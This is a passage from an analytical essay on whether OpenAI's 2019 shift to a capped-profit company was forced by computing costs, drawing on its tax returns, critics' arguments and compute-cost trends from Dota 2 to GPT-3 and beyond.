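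Her examples are weaker than her argument. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she praised AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on a fairly modest number of chips to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold won its developers a Nobel Prize and shows that valuable AI need not be enormous. But Google owned DeepMind, which was itself trying to build AGI, so AlphaFold is poor evidence for what a small charity could have done without a rich backer. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that by her account matched American models in 2025 with about a hundredth of the computing, using techniques that other researchers had already published. But OpenAI made its decision six years earlier, and the research of 2016 to 2019 is a better guide to what was possible then.

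Hao also calls AGI a "faith-based idea". The argument that OpenAI chose its costs doesn't depend on this claim, because OpenAI could have left AGI to others even if it was always achievable. The argument would be stronger without the claim, given how much AI has improved since she made it.

The nonprofit press was skeptical from the start, though for somewhat different reasons. Ruth McCambridge, in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), wrote on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had apparently "switched sectors willy-nilly". She reported OpenAI's stated reason, that it needed billions, without examining it. A month later Martin Levine, also in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), more or less accepted the cost argument, agreeing that donors would not give enough to keep OpenAI "in the game". His complaint was about accountability. He thought OpenAI should give up its nonprofit status because it had no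 structure that could guarantee its work would serve the public.

Levine also quoted a remark of Brockman's that supports the choice view better than Levine's own argument does. Brockman said the "sad truth" was that "not enough gets done in a nonprofit", while in a for-profit perhaps too much does. He didn't specify whether "not enough" meant too little to affect how AGI turns out or just less than he wanted to get done. The necessity argument works only with the first meaning, because only then was he claiming that a nonprofit would defeat the goal.

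The twelve former OpenAI employees who went to court in April 2025 do not clearly support the choice view. They asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. They opposed OpenAI's plan at the time to end the nonprofit's control of the company, which they argued would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). But they approved of the 2019 arrangement, and had called it "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", as quoted in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI naturally picked passages that helped it, but those passages are hard to read as an attack on the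 decision to take investors. The judge refused to accept the brief. In her order, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, she said that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her.

*Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories include former employees, law professors and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also tried to save nonprofit control. It says that "building AGI is not its mission" and describes it as one part of OpenAI's chosen way to pursue that mission. The view that the costs were OpenAI's own choice depends on this distinction between the mission and the means. But it does not say that OpenAI should have stayed out of the race in 2019. It accepts that the new company answered a need for capital, and says that trying to build AGI advanced the mission because nobody is better placed to make AGI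 safe than the organization building it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has given much the same answer since about 2017, when it wrote that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". In its 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI said that without more capital it would have been "overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe or beneficial AI. On this view, a lab that fell behind would have had no influence over how AGI was created and would have left it to Google.

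In *The OpenAI Mission*, a personal post from the day of the 2019 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever also argued that it is important to deal with AGI's risks before anyone builds it, because powerful systems are hard to change once people depend on them. Their example was the difficulty of adding security to the internet. This is a good reason to start work early, but it supports safety research and policy work just as much as it supports building AGI, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had to be the one to build it.

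The reply that OpenAI would have fallen behind is stronger. If Google was going to build AGI whatever OpenAI did, a small laboratory would have depended on Google to listen to its good ideas. Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable systems would have gone elsewhere, and companies rarely let outsiders inspect their unreleased products.

The reply still assumes that a laboratory behind the frontier has little influence and that OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals, and OpenAI has to show both. There is some evidence on the first. Congress heard from OpenAI's Jack Clark in April 2018, eleven months before OpenAI LP existed, so a nonprofit with modest funds could speak to legislators. But they presumably knew of OpenAI because of its frontier research, and they might have invited it less often after it had fallen behind for a few years.

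On the second, *Not for Private Gain* points out that an appeal to competitive advantage is "an implicit comparison of OpenAI and its competitors". Its signatories thought OpenAI compared badly. They cited reports that it had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, and said it had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. These events came years after 2019, so they can't show that the founders were unreasonable to trust themselves, but they do show why "better us than Google" needs evidence. The signatories also argued that the most important difference between OpenAI and its competitors was that it was a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. If they were right, every step that weakened that duty also weakened the reason to want OpenAI to win.

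They suggested that OpenAI could help another project instead of competing with it. This would have been difficult in 2019. The typical trigger for the Charter's promise to do so was a better-than-even chance that the other project would build AGI within two years. No laboratory was near that point, and the obvious candidate, DeepMind, belonged to the company OpenAI's founders wanted to beat. (Altman published new principles in April 2026 that leave the promise out, according to the unsigned article *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).)

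Hao goes further and argues that OpenAI started the race it said it had to win. In Wink's summary, Altman warned that Google or China would pursue superintelligence if OpenAI did not, although nobody else could have done so, at least not yet. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no one outside Silicon Valley would have received over $1 billion without a clear purpose. That may well be true of China in 2019, but it is much less convincing about Google, which is in Silicon Valley, already owned DeepMind and could fund research from its profits. OpenAI probably made its rivals move faster, but it seems unlikely that they would have made no progress without it.

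I think the choice view is most persuasive when it starts from OpenAI's two commitments. Its leaders wanted to be at the frontier, and they had said they would work without any need to generate a return. By 2019 they believed they could not afford to do both. The price of computing can explain why they had to give up one commitment, but not why they gave up their freedom from needing a return instead of their place at the frontier.

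Giving up frontier research would also have been much harder in 2019 than in 2015. Irpan described a feedback loop in which OpenAI attracted people who expected AGI soon, and they made it more likely to act on that expectation, which attracted more of them. After three years of such hiring, OpenAI would probably have lost many of its best researchers if it had switched to working on tools and evaluation. Its leaders had fewer options by then, largely because of the goal they had chosen and the people they had hired to pursue it.

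## What OpenAI received and spent, 2016 to 2019

OpenAI's tax returns (Form 990) list how much it spent and how much donors gave. *Openai Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofits, lists the main figures from every return since 2016. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* adds most of the detail for 2018. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
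|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 13.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| Total spending | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 | 3.3 |
| Cloud computing | 2.3 | just under 8 | 30.6 | moved to OpenAI LP |
| Cloud computing as a share of spending | 21% | 28% | 59% | – |
| Staff | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| Other costs | 1.9 | about 5 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Surplus or deficit | +2.6 | +4.6 | −1.6 | +28.6 |
| Cash and savings at year end | 1.9 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
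| Net assets at year end | 2.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 30.8 |

Net assets are what the charity would have had left after paying everything it owed. The 2019 column is not comparable with the others, because most of OpenAI's costs moved to the new company that year.

### From salaries to computing

OpenAI spent 63% of its 2016 budget on staff. Sutskever received $1.9 million that year, including a $1 million bonus, while the whole laboratory's cloud bill was $2.3 million. Spending rose by $17.4 million in 2017, with half of the increase going to staff and about a third to computing.

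Spending rose by another $22.9 million in 2018, and cloud computing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Staff costs fell slightly. The highest salary that year was $541,667, and Sutskever's had dropped to $175,000. So computing drove OpenAI's costs in 2018, but not in the two years before, when OpenAI was still hiring its first researchers.

Payroll held steady, so OpenAI's growing need for money in 2018 came almost entirely from computers. Pay may still have been a problem, because staff costs fall when researchers leave for better offers.

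OpenAI rented those computers. All the equipment it owned at the end of 2018 had cost $1.9 million, so it evidently had not bought the 5,000 GPUs that Sutskever wanted in 2017, at least not in the charity's name. He had expected that buying them and running them for a year would cost at most $18 million, and OpenAI's cloud bill for 2018 was $12.6 million more than that. But its total spending that year was only about a third of the $150 million that Brockman had given as the most it could need.

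### Whether donations kept up

From 2016 to 2018, donors gave OpenAI $96.9 million, and OpenAI spent $91.5 million. By that measure, donations kept pace with costs, even in the year when its cloud bill nearly quadrupled.

The yearly figures are less reassuring, because of how OpenAI recorded one large gift. In OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, an attachment to its 2018 return, the charity explained that a donor had promised $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI counted the gift in 2018 on its tax return, but in 2017 in its financial statements. Moving the $20 million back to the year of the promise changes the picture a lot:

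- On the tax returns, contributions rise from $33.2 million in 2017 to $49.9 million in 2018.
- By date of promise, they fall from $53.2 million to $29.9 million.

Both versions are correct. The tax return is the better guide to whether OpenAI could pay its bills in 2018, which it could. Counting donations by the date they were promised better reflects how willing donors were, and by that count new donations fell by 44% while spending rose by 80%. The drop fits Musk's departure early that year, though OpenAI did not have to publish its donors' names, and one very large gift can distort any single year.

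OpenAI also reported $15.3 million of deferred revenue at the end of 2018, which is money it had received but could not yet count as income. The return does not give the source. An advance payment from a customer is unlikely, because OpenAI reported no income from services that year. The money may have been a gift with a condition that OpenAI had not yet met, or early money connected with the new company it announced ten weeks later.

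The liability was gone by the end of 2019. If it was a gift that OpenAI counted as income once it had met the condition, then $15.3 million of the $33.6 million in contributions for 2019 had arrived the year before, and donors gave only about $18 million in new money. The exact figures are slight evidence against this. Contributions in 2019 were exactly $33,580,000, and adding deferred revenue of $15,339,251 to the year's other gifts would be unlikely to produce such a round total. The money may have gone to OpenAI LP instead.

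### Four and a half months of cash

OpenAI had $19.2 million in cash and savings at the end of 2018 and had spent an average of $4.3 million a month that year. At that rate it had a runway of about four and a half months:

19.2 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 4.5

Even this slightly overstates how long the cash would have lasted, because when costs grow during the year, average spending is lower than spending in December. If the cloud bill had grown smoothly at the pace of the previous two years, OpenAI would have been spending about $6.3 million a month by the end of 2018, and its cash would have lasted three months. Much of that cash was the unexplained deferred revenue, without which OpenAI would have had less than one month's spending in the bank. It also had $5.7 million in unpaid bills and other accrued costs, up from $0.4 million a year earlier.

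But OpenAI had always operated with little cash in reserve. The same calculation gives a runway of two months at the end of 2016 and just under three at the end of 2017, when it also owed $3 million to one or more of its own officers or directors. Its backers evidently supplied more money as it was needed. A charity with rich founders can operate that way for years, so a low bank balance doesn't prove that OpenAI was about to run out of money. The danger was that its backers now had to supply much more each time.

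Altman told Musk in an email that December that he expected the money to last about two more years, but the charity's cash could not have lasted nearly that long. He was presumably counting money that people had promised but not yet paid. Investors may have promised some of it, since OpenAI LP's first round raised more than $100 million. Together with the charity's cash, $100 million would have covered about 28 months of spending at the 2018 rate, close to his estimate.

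If that is what he meant, the two years of funding may have depended on the investors, so his email is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that OpenAI still had plenty of money when it turned to them.

### The $1 billion that donors did not give

The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in December 2015 was Musk's figure, ten times the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise. From 2016 to 2019 the charity received $130.5 million, which was 13% of the announced sum but 30% more than Altman and Brockman's original target. Later gifts brought the total to only $138.2 million by the end of 2024.

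The shortfall did not hold OpenAI back in its first three years. The founders had expected to need only a small part of the money that early. By the end of 2018 they had spent about 9% of it and had raised roughly as much. The missing money would have mattered from 2019 on, when costs were about to grow much larger.

OpenAI probably could not have gone to court to collect the rest of the $1 billion. Under the accounting rule that OpenAI cited for the $20 million gift, a charity counts an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. If the backers had made binding promises of $1 billion, OpenAI's financial statements should have included the unpaid part. Its net assets at the start of 2018, calculated from that year's figures in the statements, were about $24 million, and the $20 million promise accounted for most of that. The $1 billion was therefore probably either an amount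 the backers hoped to give or a set of conditional promises.

The headline figure was never a list of firm commitments, so OpenAI's leaders can't be blamed for giving up $870 million that they had no legal right to. The small amount they received is also weaker evidence that donors had reached their limit than it would be if donors had broken firm commitments.

### How much Musk gave

The figure given at the trial for Musk's donations, about $38 million, is consistent with the totals OpenAI published in March 2024, which were less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The charity had received $138.2 million in total by the end of 2023, so if Musk gave $38 million, other donors gave about $100 million.

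Musk therefore supplied between a quarter and a third of the money the charity raised, and less than 5% of the $1 billion he had told the others to announce. He was probably the largest single donor.

The exact figure can't be determined from the tax returns, because the public copies leave out donors' names. But the 2016 return gives some evidence about one gift. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity has to show that it has broad support, and for that test it adds up the large gifts from private donors. In OpenAI's calculation, which Siviq reproduces, the reported excess matches, to the dollar, a single gift of $3,784,637. Altman had lent OpenAI $3.75 million for its operations, and the remaining $34,637 equals the interest OpenAI recorded that year, so he had evidently turned the loan into a donation.

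That gift made up 27% of the charity's contributions in 2016. (The Associated Press found that OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman. He may have agreed to lend up to that amount, and OpenAI may have drawn only part of it.) The other $10 million in contributions that year must have come in gifts of less than about $276,000 each or through other public charities, which the test treats differently. If Musk made a large donation in 2016, he probably gave it through an intermediary such as a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. In that case, even a full list of OpenAI's donors might not have included his name.

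### Why spending seems to collapse in 2019

The spending reported in the charity's returns fell by 94% in 2019 because most of it moved to OpenAI LP, a private company that did not have to publish accounts.

The charity's figures from then on are of little use for measuring the cost of research. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the charity listed GPT-3 among its achievements for the year but reported spending $51,337 on cloud computing. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the model before it.

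Staff costs have the same problem. In 2019 the charity reported paying nine named people $1.15 million, yet its total staff costs were only $0.6 million, and it recorded ordinary salaries as a negative number. Most likely, OpenAI LP paid the charity back for staff they shared, and the charity subtracted those payments from its own costs. In 2020 the company reimbursed the charity $3.9 million for shared staff, offices and other resources.

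The returns may also leave out donated computing. The $51,337 for 2020 was a gift of computing services, which OpenAI recorded as both a donation and an expense. It reported no such gift in 2016, and in 2018 its non-cash gifts were $5 million in shares, $600,000 in intellectual property and one unexplained item worth $14,105. Either OpenAI received almost no free computing in those two years or it did not count what it received. If a cloud company gave OpenAI a discount, the returns would show only the reduced bill. The cloud figures therefore show what OpenAI paid for computing, which may have been less than the computing was worth.

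Donors kept giving after OpenAI created the company. The charity received $33.6 million in 2019, spent very little and ended the year with $28.8 million in cash. In 2020 it gave $10 million to another charity, UBI Charitable, whose name refers to universal basic income.

A critic could fairly ask why OpenAI, which said it was short of money for computers, gave away $10 million, enough to pay a third of its 2018 cloud bill. OpenAI could answer that by 2020 its costs were so high that this sum hardly mattered. Both points seem partly right. The grant is poor evidence about 2018, when OpenAI had nothing to spare, but it shows that by 2020 the charity had more donated money than it chose to put into research.

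### Where the cloud bill was heading

The tax returns make it possible to calculate the growth rate that Sutskever left out of his 2017 forecast. Between 2016 and 2018 the cloud bill rose from $2.33 million to $30.57 million, about thirteen times as much in two years. That is an average of 3.6 times a year, because 3.6 multiplied by itself is about 13. If the bill had kept growing at that rate, it would have been:

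- $110 million in 2019
- $400 million in 2020
- $1.45 billion in 2021

On these figures, OpenAI's leaders were right to expect that computing would soon cost more than $1 billion a year. The charity received an average of $39 million a year from 2017 to 2019, and the projected computing cost for 2021 is 37 times that.

The projection depends heavily on the growth rate, though, and two years of growth is limited evidence. Spending also started unusually low, because 2016 was OpenAI's first full year and it was still setting up its laboratory. Almost any new organization grows fast at that stage. If the cloud bill had only doubled every year after 2018, it would have reached about $245 million in 2021. That is still six times what donors had been giving, but a few billionaires could have covered it.

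OpenAI LP's costs for 2019 to 2021 are not public, so the projection can only be checked roughly, against later accounts that leaked in 2026. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's total costs were $12.48 billion in 2024. If the cloud bill had grown 3.6-fold each year, it alone would have reached $69 billion by then.

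Growth did slow. From 2018 to 2024, OpenAI's total spending multiplied by about 2.5 each year on average. If the cloud bill had grown at that rate, it would have been around $480 million in 2021 and passed $1 billion in 2022. The simple projection was therefore too steep, but over the first few years it may have been only about a year too early. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for research and development.

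These later figures have to be used with care. By 2024 OpenAI was a large business, with $1.11 billion in sales and marketing costs and $2.65 billion in direct costs of the products it sold, neither of which the charity had. More importantly, OpenAI could spend that much only because investors and customers had given it the money. Its spending after 2019 shows how it used their money, and without that money it might have found a cheaper way to work.

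The growth in computing bills before 2019 has a similar weakness as evidence. Each year's bill depended on which projects OpenAI's leaders chose to run and how large they made them, and extending the trend assumes they would keep making the same choices. The returns record what OpenAI paid for computing but not how much its research required, so they can't settle whether those choices were necessary.

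The full $1 billion would have given OpenAI two or three more years as a charity, a long time in AI research, but it would not have paid for frontier work indefinitely. Suppose the backers had paid the remaining $870 million and OpenAI's other costs had stayed at their 2018 level. The money would have run out during 2021 if the cloud bill had grown 3.6-fold each year, and would have lasted into 2022 if the bill had only doubled each year.

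### What donors might have given next

The returns record what donors gave, which could be much less than they would have given if OpenAI had asked for more. OpenAI reported no fundraising costs in 2016 or 2018, and it did not pay a professional fundraiser in any year. Its leaders may have spent a great deal of their own time asking rich people for money, which would not appear as a separate cost. Still, OpenAI raised $130.5 million without the kind of large fundraising team that universities and hospitals usually employ to raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

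The 2019 contributions also don't show how much the same donors would have given if OpenAI had announced in March of that year that it would remain a charity and needed much larger gifts. Donors knew by then that OpenAI had a company that could take investment and would pay for most of the research. Some may have given less because they thought the charity no longer needed them, while others may have given more because they liked the new arrangement.

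If its cloud bill had kept growing at the earlier rate and its other costs had stayed the same, OpenAI would have needed about $130 million in 2019, as much as donors gave in total from 2016 to 2019.

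## How much computing the research needed

The estimate of $130 million for 2019 is still far below the billions of dollars a year that frontier work needs for compute, according to the necessity argument's second premise. The best-known evidence for this premise, including GPT-3, appeared after OpenAI LP was formed, so OpenAI's leaders had less evidence for it in March 2019.

### A trend across the whole field

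The broadest evidence they had was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", which estimated how much arithmetic went into training fifteen well-known systems. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a whole day, or about 86 billion billion operations in total.

For most of the systems it covered, "AI and Compute" counted the operations needed to process one example and multiplied by the number of examples. For the others, it multiplied the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the training and the share of that speed the chip was likely to reach, usually a third. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

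The compute estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the growth they showed. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period.

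The trend has a serious weakness as evidence of how much computing AI research needed. The researchers picked famous systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend would rise whenever laboratories spent more, whether or not they had to. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and "being willing to pay the economic cost". OpenAI was itself willing to pay, and its 2017 game-playing bot was one of the fifteen systems.

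An appendix lists important results that needed very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind all of OpenAI's GPT models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero took nearly 20,000 times as much. So the idea that mattered most to OpenAI's later work took little compute to discover, although finding out how much it could do took far more.

In May 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware for the world's largest training runs cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy. Ten months later, its leaders were saying publicly that OpenAI would need billions. The growth trend, if it continued, could explain the increase. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, the computing used grew tenfold a year and chips never got cheaper, the hardware would cost $50 million in 2019, $500 million in 2020 and $5 billion in 2021.

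But growth that fast could not last, because on the same assumptions a single run would need $1 trillion of hardware by late 2023, which was OpenAI's estimate of the whole world's yearly hardware budget. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon.

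The growth seems to have slowed almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero by then. Anyone who had budgeted from the chart in 2018 would have greatly overestimated how much they would need to spend and how soon.

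### What OpenAI learned from Dota 2

OpenAI's own work on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, also gave it evidence that research needed a lot of computing. The work began with a simpler one-on-one version of the game. The 2017 bot trained on 256 GPUs and 60,000 CPU cores, and it beat a top professional that August. According to AM 870 The Answer, Altman testified that right after the win, Musk said they needed to "figure out how to get way more capital".

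OpenAI (2018) used 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores to train OpenAI Five, its system for playing the full game of Dota. The cores ran copies of the game so that the system could practice against itself, and the GPUs adjusted its parameters. The system played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day.

The team had expected to need new algorithms. A move in Dota may pay off only many minutes later, and most researchers thought existing methods could not learn to plan that far ahead. But the team ran an existing method at a much larger scale, and it worked "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations".

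OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota, lost to professionals in August 2018. By April 2019, OpenAI had trained it with eight times as much compute, and it beat the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one, although these games used a version of Dota that only the new one had trained on.

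I find this more persuasive than the chart because the researchers had predicted that more compute would not be enough, and they were wrong. The final match came a month after OpenAI LP's announcement, but the system had been training since June 2018, so OpenAI's leaders had already seen most of the improvement.

However, Dota suits this approach unusually well. A simulated game offers endless practice and a clear score, and the final version of the system had played for about 45,000 years. OpenAI admitted that getting so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation, though it had also used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. The system also played a simplified version of Dota, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the team tried 25, the system improved too slowly to reach professional level before the match, and the team had no time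 to find out why.

The project also cost far less than billions of dollars. As a rough illustration, if OpenAI paid one cent an hour for each processor core, 128,000 cores would cost about $31,000 a day, or a little over $9 million for ten months. That is less than a third of its cloud bill for 2018. OpenAI therefore did nearly all of the work that led to beating the world champions on a charity's budget.

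That budget still limited the team. By August 2018 it was using the vast majority of its compute to train a single model, so it could put more compute into that model only by training for longer. The run eventually lasted ten months, whereas Sutskever had argued in 2017 that breakthroughs came from runs of seven to ten days. With more machines, OpenAI might have had the same result much sooner, which would matter far more if it was in a race.

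### GPT-2 and DeepMind's accounts

OpenAI's other big result that winter, the language model GPT-2, was cheap to train. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, less than four weeks before OpenAI LP. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), worked out that OpenAI had used 32 of Google's AI chips for a week at $8 an hour each, which comes to about $43,000.

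*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gave a higher range for a model of this size, from $80,000 to $1.6 million at list prices. A single run costs close to the low figure, and repeated runs with different settings raise the total toward the high one. Even $1.6 million would have been only 5% of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2018.

GPT-2 supported the case for scaling because it was mostly a larger version of a model from the year before and produced much better text. It was reasonable to want to try a model a hundred times larger. But the cost of training GPT-2 was not itself a reason to abandon the nonprofit structure.

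DeepMind, the Google laboratory that OpenAI most feared falling behind, is a useful comparison for the cost of frontier research. It lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Its 2018 revenue was £103 million, so it spent roughly £573 million that year, or about $700 million. Staff cost £398 million, which left around £175 million for everything else, including any computing it paid for.

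In 2019 DeepMind's loss was almost the same, at £477 million, and its staff and related costs rose to £468 million, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. DeepMind had about 1,000 employees.

DeepMind, backed by one of the world's richest companies, was spending less than $1 billion a year, mostly on staff. Its accounts may understate the cost of its computing, because a parent company can charge a subsidiary very little to use its machines. But even if the true cost was several times what the accounts imply, it would not clearly have reached billions a year.

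So premise 2 was a forecast in March 2019. OpenAI made a similar forecast to Microsoft. Microsoft's technology chief testified that OpenAI had asked for more data and computing and said they would make its systems far more powerful. OpenAI's leaders had good reason to expect much larger bills, but they could not tell from the evidence how large the bills would be or how soon they would come.

### What the scaling laws and GPT-3 added

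Ten months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a given amount of compute could improve a language model, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained many transformer models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word fragment in a text.

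When they used compute as efficiently as they could, the loss (L) closely followed a simple formula, in which C is the compute in petaflop/s-days:

L = (310,000,000 ÷ C)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. With 1 petaflop/s-day, the loss is about 2.66, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely word fragments. Increasing the compute to 1,000 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss to about 1.88, equivalent to a choice among six or seven.

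The pattern held while compute grew about a hundred million times, so a laboratory could test small models and predict fairly well how a big one would do before paying for it. This made a large investment much less risky. But halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as diminishing returns, since each doubling of the model or the data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

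Still, nobody can use the formula to work out how much compute OpenAI needed, because nobody knows what loss would amount to AGI. The compute needed for a given ability could also change with better training methods. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models and much less of it to train on more text. DeepMind later trained Gopher and Chinchilla with nearly the same amount of compute, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists as 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and four times as much training text, and it performed better.

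The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained was only the size of GPT-2. OpenAI could probably have discovered the scaling laws on its 2018 budget, but it would have needed more money to build the enormous models that the laws implied were worth training.

The first of these was GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers described eight versions of it. The largest had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word fragments. By the rule of thumb for training costs, that takes

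6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

which is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. A chip sustaining 30 trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years.

GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. Experts at a workshop on the model found it remarkable that this ability came merely from scaling up the model and its training data. One of them compared the project to a particle accelerator experiment, as Sutskever had compared AI clusters to accelerators three years earlier.

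GPT-3 is the result people most often have in mind when they say that scaling worked, and its final training run seems to have cost only a few million dollars. *The training cost curve is doing something weird*, a blog post that averages other people's estimates, puts the cost at about $4.6 million. That is less than a tenth of what donors gave OpenAI in 2018, so a charity could have afforded the final run. The seven smaller versions together used about 14% as much compute as the largest, so testing the idea at smaller sizes cost even less. OpenAI also had to pay for failed experiments, salaries and the computers that ran GPT-3 for its users, and the total could have been many times the cost of the final run.

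The later bills were much larger. *Report on frontier model training* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost half a billion dollars, and cites leaks indicating that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data that year. OpenAI had never received close to that much in donations in a single year.

Kaplan's scaling laws and GPT-3 make the 2019 bet look well judged, but OpenAI's leaders made it before these results existed. Others with the same evidence at the time could reasonably have waited for more.

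### Catching up gets cheaper, leading gets dearer

The cost of AI depends on whether a laboratory wants to reach a fixed level of ability or stay ahead of everyone else. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls very fast. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that slightly beat GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, roughly 1/600 of what OpenAI had paid in 2019. The cost had fallen by an average of 60% a year.

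If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 followed the same trend, it would have been under $50,000 by 2025. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests even larger savings, with the compute needed for a given ability falling about 60-fold a year, though a commenter thought the method overestimated the decline.

The price of using a model of fixed ability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI's costs, estimates that this price is falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, but also finds that the cost of running the best available models has been rising three- to 18-fold a year. Developers have used the savings to build and run systems that need more computing.

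Every improvement in chips and methods therefore helps a laboratory that studies last year's models. These improvements also help a laboratory at the frontier, but they help its rivals too, so it has to keep spending more to hold its place.

A single published training cost can hide this difference. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, calculated from 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered only the official training. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. Taken alone, the figure made frontier AI look affordable for a charity. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* likewise states that its estimates cover the compute for final training runs and "nothing more".

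DeepSeek also started later, after other companies had spent a great deal finding out what worked. V3 is good evidence that a company can follow others cheaply, but much weaker evidence of what it would have cost to get there first. The same caution applies to the few million dollars for GPT-3.

OpenAI's yearly spending on compute gives a better idea of the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion for 2025 and Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. With the tax returns and the leaked figure for 2022, the path looks like this:

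| Year | OpenAI's spending on compute |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3 million |
| 2018 | $30.6 million |
| 2022 | Over $400 million, including data |
| 2025 | About $16 billion |
| 2026 | About $50 billion, planned |

(A Bloomberg headline in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race* has Brockman testifying that OpenAI spent $30 million on computing in 2017. That matches the tax return for 2018, so he may have been a year out.)

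The forecast of billions a year eventually came true, but apparently not in the first three years. Spending grew about 1.9-fold a year from 2018 to 2022, much more slowly than in the charity's last years, and about 3.4-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. These rates are rough, because the 2022 figure was leaked and is only a minimum, and because OpenAI may have paid Microsoft less than the market price. Even so, OpenAI's compute bill seems not to have reached billions a year until after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

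OpenAI's need for computing is still growing quickly. In July 2026 it expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

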